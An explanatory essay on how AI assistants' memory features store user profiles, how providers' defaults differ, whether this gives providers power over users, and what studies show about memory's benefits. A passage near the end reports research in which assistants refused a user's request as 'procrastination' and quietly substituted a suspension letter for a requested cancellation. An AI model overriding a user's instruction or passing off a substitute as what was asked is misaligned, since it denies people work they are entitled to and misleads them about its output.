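# Who holds an AI assistant's memory: personalisation, user data and the power of providers

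## What a personal assistant stores about its user, and where

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. Widely used examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI. Early versions carried no information about the user from one conversation to the next. Current versions keep some information for use in later conversations, and this information is the assistant's memory. The memory forms a profile of the user, which can include conclusions the user never stated. The company that runs the assistant, its provider, usually keeps the memory on its own servers and sets the rules for its use.

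An assistant with memory saves users from having to explain their job, their diet or how they like their emails written more than once. It also leaves a company holding a detailed and growing record of each user, and people disagree about how much power this gives the company. Much of the disagreement depends on what the record contains, who writes it and where it is stored.

### How a model without memory remembers

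An assistant is built around a language model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that training has tuned to continue text. The model retains nothing of an exchange after producing its reply, so engineers call it stateless. For this reason, Zweifel-Keegan finds the spread of chatbots with memories a little surprising in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

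Within a conversation, the app has to send the earlier messages to the model again with each new one. Memory between conversations works similarly. The app saves some text, and when the user returns, it adds the saved text that seems relevant to the model's input along with the new message. For example, if the input includes a note that the user is vegetarian, the model suggests recipes without meat.

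An app that stores only a handful of short notes can include all of them in each conversation, but one that stores years of conversation needs to search for relevant passages. One common method turns each stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages about similar things. The app converts the new message in the same way and fetches the passages whose numbers are closest. Zweifel-Keegan warns that this makes deletion harder. The fetched passages go into new conversations, which the company may also log (including hidden intermediate steps), so a single fact can end up in many places.

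The memory is stored outside the model, so a different model could use the same notes, and the notes could be kept on a machine that belongs to someone other than the model's provider. Providers have reasons to keep the model and the memory together, but the basic design does not require it.

### The kinds of storage

The simplest store is a standing instruction, which the user writes once and the app adds to every conversation. It is kept in the user's account, where the user can read all of it. Vonk (2026) compares the makers' help pages in *Which AI assistant?* and puts ChatGPT's limit at 1,500 characters on free accounts and 5,000 on paid ones. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives a standing request for vegetarian recipes as an example.

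Saved memory entries are short notes about the user, also stored in the user's account. The user can tell the assistant what to save, but the assistant also writes notes unprompted. Meta says that when this happens on Meta AI, the words "Memory updated" appear under a message, and a tap opens the list of saved details. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the company keeps the notes as short files sorted by topic, which the user can open, edit or delete. The French company Mistral is stricter. According to its *What is the Memories feature?*, it saves only what users have explicitly stated, not what their messages imply.

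Past conversations are also a store of user data. They are kept in the account's history, where the user can reread them, but the user cannot see in advance which passages the app will fetch when answering. Claude's search appears as a step in the chat, with links to the old conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT may list sources under a reply, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the list can omit some of what shaped the answer.

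Users have less direct control over a summary, because the system writes it. ChatGPT's newer memory keeps a broad summary of the user on OpenAI's servers and continually rewrites it. The user can read a version of it and type corrections, but OpenAI describes that version as a high-level view that may leave out details ChatGPT can still use. Gemini also has a memory summary, which users can view and edit. Claude had a similar summary, which the system refreshed every 24 hours, until Anthropic moved personal accounts to topic files.

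Projects are folders with their own instructions and files. The user uploads the files and can see them. Anthropic gives each project a separate memory, so divorce papers in one project need not come up in an unrelated conversation.

Connected accounts may be the largest store. Much of what is in a mailbox or calendar comes from other people, such as colleagues, shops and clinics. The originals stay in the mail or calendar service, where the user can read them, and the assistant fetches parts as needed. Google's version, Personal Intelligence, can draw on Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and search history once the user opts in. Traces of what the assistant fetches remain in the chats. Google tells users who want to remove something Gemini has learned this way to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app, since either step alone leaves a copy that Gemini can still access.

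A provider could also adjust the model's parameters for one person. Nobody could read the altered parameters as a list of facts or correct them line by line. None of the four big providers describes making such adjustments in its help pages on memory. They do train their shared models on many users' chats, but this changes the model for everyone, and its purpose is not to remember individual users.

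### One user over a month

Suppose a user, Nadia, opens an account and leaves every memory feature on. In her first week she asks for five quick dinners and mentions that she is vegetarian, and the assistant saves a note of this. The note is declared data, because it records something she stated herself. She knows she said it, and if the note is wrong she will recognise the mistake at once.

Over the next three weeks she asks about pain in her left knee eleven times, mostly after midnight. Each complaint about the stairs is declared data as well. The number and timing of her questions are observed data, because she never stated them and the system recorded them from what she did. Observed data is usually accurate, but it can be interpreted in different ways.

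By the end of the month, the system has added a line to its summary that Nadia is anxious about her health. She did not say so, and no log entry records it. The system concluded it from what she said and did, which makes it inferred data. The conclusion may be right, but she may equally be training for a race and losing patience, or asking on behalf of her mother, who has the same knee problem. If she later asks whether a walking holiday is a good idea, the reply may offer extra reassurance or suggest gentler routes, and she will not see the inference behind it.

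If she finds the line and deletes it, the eleven conversations are still in her history, and a model that receives them as input can reach the same conclusion again even though it is no longer stored. Under OpenAI's instructions, a user who wants to remove a remembered fact has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where the fact first came up, then check the summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps. ChatGPT also offers a "Don't mention this again" option, which reduces later references to a fact but doesn't delete its source.

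### What four assistants keep by default

Each provider would keep a different record of Nadia's month, and the clearest difference is in what they store about her knee. Unless the user opts in, Anthropic excludes health, religion, politics, ethnicity and similar subjects from Claude's memory. The company gives a gluten allergy as an example of something that needs the opt-in. Vegetarianism presumably does not, unless Nadia's reasons are religious. So by default Claude would save her diet and leave out her knee, and it should leave out her anxiety too. Her conversations remain in her history, however, and on a paid plan Claude can search them by default.

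ChatGPT and Gemini have no such default. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information the user shares, and advises using a non-personalised temporary chat for anything the user wants kept out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the answers published with it say that, with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its replies. Meta AI is somewhere in between, since it saves relevant details unprompted, but the user may have to ask it to save details on certain topics, which Meta does not list.

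The most systematic comparison of retention and training is *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, which King, Klyman and colleagues presented at the AI ethics conference AIES in 2025. They collected 28 documents, most from May 2025, from six US developers (the four above, plus Amazon and Microsoft) and coded them by hand, mainly against the principles of California's consumer privacy law. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Anthropic, previously the exception, switched to this default during the study. Business customers' chats were generally excluded from training by default.

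For Amazon, the finding rests on a notice in the chat window, because the written policies did not mention AI training. The team also took "may use" to mean "uses" unless a company ruled the practice out. A policy sets out what a company permits itself to do, which may be more than it does. Still, users have little else to go on, and the policies took work to find, with OpenAI's alone spread over at least six documents.

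In the table below, the retention periods for ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI come from that study, and those for Gemini from Google's October 2026 notice.

| Assistant | Memory | How long chats stay | Training on personal users' chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default in 2025, as King and colleagues found; OpenAI's current help page gives no default | No fixed limit | Yes, unless the user switches it off |
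| Gemini | On by default at its UK launch | 18 months, which the user can change; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on |
| Claude | On by default on personal plans | Five years, or 30 days if the user has opted out of training | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Meta AI | Saves details unprompted | As long as Meta considers necessary | Yes; King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out |

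Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes Gemini's Memory setting as on by default. Google's October 2026 notice lists Memory among the features for which the company relies on the user's consent under EU and UK law. It is not obvious how Memory can be on by default and also rely on consent.

The settings matter as much as the defaults, because some of them control more than one thing. OpenAI has separate settings for memory and training, so Nadia could have an assistant that remembers her while keeping her chats out of the training of future models. Google ties the two together. Its "Keep activity" setting is on by default for adults, according to Google, and turning it off keeps future chats out of training unless the user sends feedback. Turning it off also disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Calendar and Drive and, by Vonk's account, stops memory from working.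 A Gemini user who wants personalisation therefore has to accept training on their chats.

Deleting a chat does not always remove all the information kept from it. In ChatGPT and Claude, any memory entry the assistant made from the chat remains until the user deletes it separately. Once human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original. King and colleagues note that a model may also continue to use what it learned from text in training after the company has deleted that text.

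Meta can combine more data about a user than the other three. Meta AI already draws on a user's age, gender and activity across the company's apps. In *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026), Meta added information that outside businesses send it, with a setting to manage this information. Meta (2025) also announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with its AI to help select the posts and advertisements people see, though this depends on the region. Google states that it does not currently use Gemini chats to show ads, and promises to tell users if that changes.

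Some of the information Meta collects is about people who have told its assistant nothing. Naidu (2025) notes in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that the revised privacy policy also covers what others tell Meta's AI about a user. Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which drew on the agent's internal instructions, Muse maps its users' contacts as well as the users, and some of those contacts have never used it. If Nadia complains about her knee to a friend who has Muse, the complaint could be stored in a record that she has no settings page to view.

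## The argument that memory gives providers power

Nadia gets better recipes because her assistant remembers that she is vegetarian. People who worry about memory in the provider's hands can accept this. Their argument is that the record that improves her answers also gives the company a hold over her. It has five premises:

1. An assistant needs a lasting profile of a user to adapt closely to that user.
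2. The provider writes the profile, stores it and can read it.
3. A user who leaves the provider loses the profile.
4. Whoever holds the profile can use it to steer the user, that is, to shape what the user sees, believes or buys.
5. Whoever can steer someone without that person's agreement has power over them.

Therefore personalisation can move control from users to providers, even while it serves the users well.

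The conclusion is about what providers can do, so it could be true even if no provider had ever misused a profile. Premises 1 to 4 are factual claims, and each may turn out false or only partly true. For example, a provider might know a great deal about Nadia and still find her hard to influence. Premise 5 is a claim about what power is.

Even if Nadia could move her profile to a rival in a minute, her provider could still steer her for as long as she stayed and failed to notice. The prospect of losing the profile matters only once she has noticed, because it gives her a reason to stay anyway. Whether she would lose it depends on how companies build their products. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, argue that a "context flywheel" can make switching harder when the accumulated data stays trapped inside one platform, and that open protocols could let conversation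 history and memory move between applications. Some observers think providers have little reason to want that. CMSWire's *I Spoke With Sam Altman* describes memory as OpenAI's "real moat", though this is an interviewer's reading of a conversation with the company's chief executive, not a strategy OpenAI has announced.

### Power as dependence

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to treating power as something a person or group simply has. To say that X has power means little, Emerson argued, until one adds over whom. Power belongs to a relationship, and its source is the other party's dependence:

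power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B depends more on A the more B cares about the things A helps B to get. B depends less on A as those things become available elsewhere, allowing for what B would have to give up to switch. Emerson left the exact relationship between these factors and dependence to empirical research. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries.

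Two sides usually depend on each other, and the side that depends less has more power. In Emerson's example, two children have only each other to play with. A third child moves in and befriends one of them, who then needs the other less and slowly comes to dominate their games, although nobody planned it. A provider is like the child with the new friend. It needs customers but has many besides Nadia, who has only one assistant that knows her.

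Memory increases Nadia's dependence in two ways. It makes the assistant more valuable to her, and it makes rivals poorer substitutes because they start without her history. Assistants that act for their users could increase this dependence further. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* points out that an agent renewing someone's driving licence might need their calendar, medical records and bank statements. On Emerson's account, the better the provider serves Nadia, the more power it gains over her.

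This power becomes visible only when the provider asks for something the user would rather refuse, such as a higher price or looser privacy terms. Google already requires Gemini users who want memory to let it train on their chats. Their acceptance doesn't show that they are dependent, because many may not mind the requirement or know about it.

Emerson identified four changes that would restore the balance. The weaker party can care less about what the stronger one supplies, or find it elsewhere. The stronger party can start to value the weaker one more, or lose its alternatives to the weaker one, typically because the weaker parties join together. Nadia could rely on her assistant less, or keep her record in a form that other assistants can use. Alone, she can do little to make a large company value her business, but users acting together, or a legislature acting for them, could do more.

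Emerson distinguished these changes from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party adjusts their values until meeting the demand no longer bothers them. If Nadia stops minding who reads her chats, she has nothing to complain about, but the company still has power over her.

### Power as unchecked control

Emerson measures power by the resistance a party could overcome. This definition doesn't fully cover assistants, because a user who doesn't notice that an answer has steered her offers no resistance.

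In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Pettit starts instead by asking what makes a person unfree. "Republican" here refers to a tradition going back to the Roman republic. In that tradition, a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the slave can do as he likes only while the master allows it. Pettit compares this to a person facing several open doors and a doorkeeper who could shut any of them. A modern case is an employee whose boss can fire them at will, however pleasant the boss is.

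This condition is called domination. In Pettit's 1996 formulation, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other could make. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misrepresenting it, whether by deception or by manipulating how the person perceives it. Misrepresentation is the important form for assistants. If Nadia asks about walking holidays, her assistant can't stop her booking any of them, but it could describe a paying hotel chain's routes as gentle on the knees and leave out the others.

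*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies Pettit's definition to social media and advertising algorithms and the companies behind them. In one example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser so that targeted advertisements don't follow him across devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, yet he has changed his behaviour because of what the system might do. A user is in much the same position if they avoid mentioning a drinking problem because the assistant will remember it.

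### A provider that never misuses a profile

Suppose the company behind Nadia's assistant is benevolent. It has only used her profile to give her better answers, and its managers intend to keep it that way.

On Emerson's definition, a company that behaves well still has power over its user, although its restraint means the power shows less often. She depends on it as much as she would on a less scrupulous company with the same product, and perhaps more, since good conduct makes the service more attractive.

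Under Pettit's definition, whether a benevolent provider dominates Nadia depends on law, auditing and competition. Its good intentions don't reduce its domination, since she would still be relying on them to last. Domination comes in degrees, and depends partly on how much difficulty or danger the stronger party would face if it interfered. A company that would face detection, heavy fines and mass departures therefore dominates its users less than one that could change their profiles unnoticed.

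It also depends on what Nadia has agreed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* retells Pettit's story of Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. When Bob refuses her a drink, he interferes with her choice but doesn't dominate her, because he is acting on her instructions. Nadia could make a similar arrangement with her assistant, asking it to stop discussing symptoms after midnight. Accepting a privacy policy is a much weaker form of agreement, because the company wrote the policy and can change it, as Anthropic did over training on users' chats.

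Some philosophers think talk of domination is only an obscure way of describing how secure a person is from interference. On their view, Nadia has lost very little if misuse is very unlikely. Republicans reply that the aim should be to reduce the master's power, whereas this view would settle for a kinder master. A more practical reply is that a company that treats its users well may stop doing so under a new owner. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, people feared that their genetic data would be auctioned.

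Pettit's definition may also cover too much. Any stranger in an alley has the capacity to mug a passer-by, and *Does a Mugger Dominate?* uses this case to argue that a mere capacity to interfere is far too broad a test. Pettit now distinguishes a mugger's passing opportunity from control that rests on a lasting imbalance between two parties. A provider's control over a profile is lasting, because it continues as long as the company runs the servers and writes the rules. This answers part of the objection, but it would still be doubtful whether a provider facing strong checks dominates anyone.

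### Memory power asymmetry

The most developed attempt to link power to memory itself comes from marketing theory. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, start from the observation that people forget. Friends and colleagues forget the details of old quarrels, which makes it easier to forgive and to change. An AI system keeps the details unless someone designs it not to.

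Dorri and Zwick use the term "memory power asymmetry" for a structural imbalance in which one party can record, keep, retrieve and connect the history the two share far better than the other. Only that party can then choose which parts of the history to bring up and how to interpret them. The advantage has four dimensions: persistence (how long memories last), accuracy (how closely they match what happened), accessibility (how easily the holder can find and use them) and integration (how far they connect across time, topics and channels). Dorri and Zwick stress that even a benevolent AI that respects privacy has this advantage.

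They describe four mechanisms by which memory gives providers power. In strategic memory deployment, the system chooses which past episodes to mention, for example by reminding a user of last January's regretted purchases just as they consider a new one. Narrative control is authority over the account of what happened, which matters most in a dispute where one side has logs and the other has only recollections. Dependence asymmetry applies Emerson's idea to memory. The user comes to rely on the system to remember commitments and preferences, but the system doesn't rely on the user's memory in the same way. In vulnerability accumulation, the system gradually gathers information about a person's fears, temptations and money troubles, which shows where that person is easiest to influence.

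Economists study information asymmetry, in which one side of a deal knows something the other never knew, such as a used car's faults. Nadia, by contrast, knew what she typed about her knee. But a year later the provider can do more with their shared history than she can, and this asymmetry grows with every conversation.

The framework fits current assistants imperfectly. In one of Dorri and Zwick's illustrations, a provider cites archived conversations against a user who has no comparable record, but the big assistants let users reread their own chats. Nadia still lacks the full summary the system has built from her chats, and she has no easy way to search three years of them for patterns. The assistant's memory is also not always accurate, as the guess about her anxiety may show. A wrong profile can still give the provider influence, especially if she can't see it to dispute it.

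Dorri and Zwick's paper is conceptual and presents no data, and its propositions have yet to be tested. One is that well-being rises as the asymmetry grows from low to moderate, then falls once people begin to feel watched or dependent. Dorri and Zwick suggest comparing assistants that keep conversations for 30 days with ones that keep them for two years.

### How fast usefulness grows with memory

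Brcic (2025) claims in *The Memory Wars* that doubling an assistant's memory more than doubles its usefulness, and calls this "Network Effect 2.0". The effect would also make the assistant harder to leave.

Brcic supports this claim by analogy with two rules of thumb about networks. Metcalfe's law ties a network's value to the number of possible pairs of members, and Reed's law ties it to the number of possible groups. If stored memories combine as members do, going from 10 memories to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190 and the number of possible groups from about a thousand to about a million. Brcic also reports from personal experience that an assistant with a long history gave a useful analysis of the author's blind spots and became the author's preferred assistant for complex tasks.

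Neither shows that usefulness follows the curve. Most combinations of memories may be worthless. Nadia's diet, for example, has little to do with her knee. Each new memory could just as plausibly add less than the last, since the note that she is vegetarian improves every recipe while her twelfth complaint about the stairs adds almost nothing. Brcic acknowledges that researchers still need to measure the curve.

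How much power a provider gains from holding a user's profile depends on how the profile's usefulness grows with time. If it grows faster the longer someone uses the assistant, a new assistant may take years to catch up, and switching becomes steadily harder. If a few weeks of use provide most of the benefit, leaving is a nuisance that many people would put up with. The argument holds in both cases, but the provider has much less power in the second.

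### Is this just good service?

A defender of AI memory can compare the provider to a family doctor who keeps notes on a patient for twenty years, or a tailor who remembers a customer's measurements. Both become harder to replace over time, and either could mislead the customer for profit. Yet people don't usually feel that their tailor controls their lives. They chose the tailor, they benefit from being known, and they can go elsewhere. The defender can say the same of Nadia, who can delete entries, use a temporary chat or switch memory off. The company also has reason to treat her well, because it wants to keep her as a customer. Some people hope that assistants fitted to each user will make cultural influence less concentrated.

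Republican theory allows for this defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that markets need not involve domination, and that well-ordered ones might reduce it. Hamilton grants that newspapers and television raise similar concerns about influence, and counts some user controls, such as Apple's option to ask apps not to track, as a form of "antipower". Hamilton answers the objection that users can simply leave by arguing that avoiding data-gathering altogether would mean disconnecting almost entirely from the internet. This reply is weaker for assistants, since a person can give up one assistant's memory and keep their email.

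I find the tailor a poor comparison, because an assistant may know about a person's health, work, marriage and debts all at once, while a tailor knows little beyond their measurements. The doctor is a better comparison, but it supports the critics as well as the defenders. Doctors have power over their patients, which is why they have duties of confidentiality and why a patient can often have records sent to a new practice. The service is acceptable partly because of those constraints.

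It is also less clear that Nadia's choice is free. She accepted memory in her first week, when she had no record to lose. By the third year she does have one, and her original consent doesn't settle whether she stays freely. The defenders would be largely right if she could still leave easily, find out about misuse and do something about it.

### Four tests of control

Whether users are in that position comes down to four questions:

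- Who can inspect and correct the profile?
- Who can leave with it?
- Who decides what it is used for?
- Who limits how far the assistant adapts?

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report from a March 2026 workshop, finds that most personalisation systems give people little visibility into how the system represents them, limited ability to correct that representation, and few practical controls that carry over between platforms.

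Keeping the questions separate helps because a user can have one kind of control without the others. Nadia might be able to read her whole profile but have no say over whether her provider uses it to choose her advertisements. She might take a complete copy to a rival while her old provider keeps using the original. Being able to leave reduces her dependence in Emerson's sense. If she can decide how a provider uses her profile and enforce that decision, this removes some of the unchecked control that concerns Pettit.

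An assistant can overstep the limits on adaptation without anyone misusing the data, so these limits are easy to overlook. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied assistants that let their picture of a user override the user's current instruction. In one public report, a user asked for a last image prompt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and declined to help. Yang searched for such reports and selected from the results, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

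In an experiment with 360 participants, fewer people completed the task when the assistant openly resisted an instruction, but the letters they sent followed the instruction. When the assistant instead supplied a letter suspending an arrangement in place of one cancelling it, 75% sent the substitute. Many of them may have come to prefer suspending the arrangement, but 11 of those who sent the substitute still gave cancellation as their final intention.

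## Whether deep personalisation needs a lasting profile

Whether deep personalisation needs a lasting profile depends on what the assistant is adapting to. If Nadia types "five dinners, no meat, under half an hour", the message contains everything the assistant needs. If she pastes in her partner's allergies and the contents of her fridge, the assistant needs those facts for one session, and the provider could delete them when she closes the window. But one conversation can't show that she gives up on any recipe with more than ten ingredients. To adapt to that pattern, the assistant needs some record that lasts between conversations.

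So personalisation does need a lasting profile when it relies on patterns, or on facts that users don't want to keep repeating. It is less clear how much this improves the answers and how large a record it requires.

### Which conversations are worth storing

An assistant may need to remember a topic for one user but not for another. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who works on her recipes over many months and only occasionally asks about travel, and Bob, who is planning a honeymoon and only occasionally wants a recipe. An assistant with limited storage should keep Alice's recipe conversations and Bob's travel plans.

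The team generated 20 artificial users with 15 to 20 months of conversations each. They planted about 53 facts per user that a good memory ought to keep, and gave each memory system room for 200 entries. A system called Mem0 held the planted facts for 52% of the time they were relevant when it stored material from every conversation, and for 62% when the researchers told it which conversations belonged to long-running projects so that it could skip the rest. A second system, Memory-R1, improved from 56% to 61%.

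Those gains depended on perfect information about the user. When a language model had to infer which conversations mattered, two of the three methods did worse than storing everything, and the third did only slightly better. The third also handled change poorly and kept treating a topic as a project after the user had finished with it.

The experiment shows that leaving things out can improve a record, at least when space is short (the advantage shrank as storage grew). It can't show that memory improves answers, because it only compares ways of storing information. As a rough indication of scale, the 53 facts came from an average of 314,000 tokens, or word fragments, about the length of two or three novels. The researchers chose the facts before generating the conversations, so real chats might contain more worth keeping.

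### Memory against no memory

The most direct test comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which 87 people ran a prompt in their ChatGPT accounts that drew up a profile of them and listed their recent queries. They edited the profile and added events from the past month. A model then answered each selected query twice, once with nine entries from the person's profile and once with none, and the person said which answer they preferred.

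When the model had an ordinary instruction to use memories where relevant, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without it in 41.9%. The rest were ties. With an instruction to bring in personal context whenever possible, 34.6% of comparisons favoured the answer with memory and 49.3% the answer without it. With an instruction to use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, people narrowly preferred the answer with memory, by 43.3% to 40.6%.

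Memory did poorly in this test, but the researchers excluded the queries where it should help most, which are those that depend on earlier conversations, such as a request to carry on with last week's plan. They also picked the pairs in which memory had changed the answer most, so the results don't describe everyday use. The results do suggest that personal details often add nothing to a question that makes sense by itself.

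In the same study, two automatic evaluators given the same comparisons chose the answer with memory 67% and 81% of the time, while the people themselves chose it 45% of the time. This gap is a reason to be careful with other results in this field, because researchers often use AI models as judges of personalisation when human judges are expensive. These models may reward an answer for mentioning the user.

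The benefits of memory might take longer to appear. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had no memory, another's received summaries of the previous days' chats, and a third's received a description of the user based on a long intake survey. People in both personalised groups noticed that the chatbot had more information about them. But ratings of its usefulness and competence rose over the five days at about the same rate in all three groups. A company that looked only at users with memory would have seen these ratings rise and might have attributed the increase to memory.

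Five days is still short, and the researchers set a new topic each day, so the chatbot had few chances to follow anything up. *UXBench Pro* (2026) plausibly suggests that a profile helps only when the best answer depends on the user and the conversation hasn't yet revealed enough about them. Often it has, because the user has already typed the relevant facts into the question.

### Describing oneself and being observed

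Users could also write a short description of themselves, which would spare the system from learning about them over months. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested something close to this with 530 people from 52 countries. Two years earlier, these people had rated chatbot answers and written a few sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. They now compared four models without knowing which was which:

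- a generic model, chosen as giving the best first answer in 22.0% of trials
- a generic model with a description of the user added to its input, 17.7%
- a model trained on everyone's ratings pooled together, 28.5%
- a model trained on everyone's ratings that also learned a separate numerical code for each person, 31.8%

Picking at random would have given each model 25%. The model given a written description came last, mainly because it wrote shorter answers, and people tend to prefer longer ones. Some descriptions contained only facts such as age and job, while others were AI-written summaries of the person's ratings and statements. The result is therefore weak evidence about notes that users write for a particular task.

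People rated the individually adapted model only about 1.5 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. Most of the improvement came from learning what people in general like, which doesn't require a profile of any individual.

When participants were shown what they had written two years before, 92% said it still reflected their preferences. A few sentences about general preferences for tone and style may therefore stay accurate for years without anyone monitoring the user. Participants also rated personalisation based on what they chose to say as more acceptable than methods that inferred things about them, at 74 points to 53.

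When the task is to write as the user, a profile built from observation works better than the user's description of themselves. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026) built profiles of 20 employees of one organisation from 90 days of their messages and meeting transcripts. The employees ranked replies to imagined work situations by how well each matched the way they would communicate. Replies based on these profiles came first 42.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% for generic replies, which used no information about the employee, and 25.0% for replies based on the employee's answers to a 92-item questionnaire.

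People don't always know how they come across. One participant had said they rarely made others laugh, but changed their mind after seeing examples from their own meetings. However, the observed profile came with excerpts of the person's behaviour and the questionnaire version didn't, so these examples, rather than greater accuracy, may explain much of its advantage. Participants also rejected the system's assessment in about a third of their reviews.

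### Where more history stops helping

In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding user history one step at a time. They used six tasks from LaMP, a standard set of personalisation tests that includes predicting a user's product ratings and writing headlines in an author's style. Quality peaked when the model received five of the user's past records and fell slightly at ten. Meanwhile, the share of cases in which history made the result worse than using none rose from 23.2% to 31.7%.

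They also replaced the user's records with similar ones from other people, and overall quality fell by less than 1%. Past records therefore seem to help partly as worked examples of the task, whoever they belong to. But on a finer measure, the replacements raised the probability the model gave to the correct answer by about 40% less than the user's own records had, so the user's own history contributed something.

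In *PersonaFactor* (2026), performance on personalised question answering similarly improved quickly with the first few items of history and then levelled off. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) found that a condensed profile was better than a person's raw history at predicting what would persuade them, and that extra records sometimes made the prediction worse. This is partly because models use whatever they receive. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems fetch entries even when none is relevant, and that the models then rely on them too much.

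A system may need to read only a little of a user's history at a time and still have to store a lot of it. *Memory Tax* (2026) reports that simple search scored 46.8% on *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a benchmark whose 1,000 simulated users reveal their preferences indirectly, while fetching about 1.5% of the history. It scored 48.7% when fetching 2.8%. Two systems trained specifically to manage memory scored 42.1% and 48.4%. But the search could draw on the whole history, and the relevant part changes with the question.

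The levelling off has exceptions. In *CoPA* (2026), another test of personalised question answering, the full history gave the largest gains. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), models imitated one person's messages better with more history, up to about eight years, after which the results flattened and then declined slightly. Benchmarks may also undervalue long histories. *AlpsBench* (2026) points out that many of them use artificial dialogues, which lack the indirect ways real people express themselves. Helping a model understand indirect expression should be one of the main uses of a long history.

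Even the exceptions don't support Brcic's claim that doubling an assistant's memory more than doubles its usefulness. The imitation study found steady gains, and most of the other studies found gains that shrank. If assistants in everyday use behave the same way, a rival could provide most of the benefit within weeks. A long record is most likely to keep its value for long projects and for writing in the user's voice.

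### Planning a week's meals

Suppose Nadia wants a meal plan from an assistant she has never used, and pastes in this 100-word note:

> I'm vegetarian but eat eggs and cheese. I cook for two on weeknights and for four on Sundays. Weeknight dinners should take under 40 minutes and use one or two pans. I have an oven, a hob and a blender, but no microwave. My partner can't eat peanuts. We like Indian, Italian and Mexican food, and neither of us likes aubergine or blue cheese. Our budget is £70 a week including lunches, which are leftovers. I shop on Saturdays. Please repeat ingredients across meals so nothing goes to waste, give quantities in grams, and put a shopping list at the end.

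That is enough for a usable plan. Her old assistant, with a year of her chats, could also draw on things the note leaves out:

- the dishes it suggested recently, so that it can avoid repeating them
- the suggestions she turned down, and the chickpea curry she has asked for six times
- the Thursdays when she gives up on the plan and asks at nine in the evening what she can make with eggs
- the gradual change in what she asks for, such as cheaper meals since October
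- the batch-cooking scheme she started in March, and how far she got with it
- the sore knee, which might be a reason to avoid recipes that keep her standing at the stove

She could add most of these to the note in a few lines if she thought of them. But she can't write down a habit she hasn't noticed, and Thursdays may be one. Such habits are the strongest argument for keeping a long record, though in her case it would only make one dinner a week easier.

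The chats could also mislead the assistant. They record what Nadia asked for, which may not be what she cooked, and a month of gluten-free recipes might have been for a visiting friend. The assistant also has to work out how much weight to give each fact. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes a fact that should always govern a food order, such as being vegetarian, from one that should only sometimes influence it, such as a liking for Sichuan food. The words "can't eat" and "like" in the note already make this distinction.

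### Whether the provider has to hold the profile

If Nadia keeps her note and uses it again next week, it is a lasting profile. She can keep it in a file on her laptop, so no provider needs to store it between uses. The first premise can therefore be true even if the second, that the provider holds the profile, is false.

This also works for profiles that a system has learned. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used profiles from ChatGPT with models from three companies. Under the ordinary instruction, people preferred answers with memory by 44.1% to 34.9% when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote them, and by 48.1% to 36.5% when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, they preferred the answers without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%. Claude used the ChatGPT profiles at least as well as OpenAI's own model did, so Gemini's poor result is probably due to how it handles personal details rather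 than where the profiles came from.

The employees in Shang and colleagues' study likewise exported their own messages and ran the profiling software on their own laptops. The software produced a written profile that they could read and that other models could use. But the software relied on an OpenAI model for the analysis, so storing a profile on one's own laptop doesn't by itself keep its contents from a provider.

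The individual codes in the *PRISM-X* experiment are harder to separate from the provider. Each code is a set of numbers that the researchers trained together with one particular model. A user couldn't produce one without access to that model's parameters, and it wouldn't work with a different model. Whoever trains the model therefore has to be involved in this kind of personalisation. In the experiment, however, the code added little to what the model had learned from everyone else.

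A provider that doesn't store the profile still sees whatever part of it the user sends with a request, unless the model runs on the user's own machine. But the provider doesn't need to see the whole profile. The models in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* received nine entries at a time, and an assistant could plan Nadia's dinners from her note without receiving the eleven conversations about her knee.

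## Who writes the profile and who can read it

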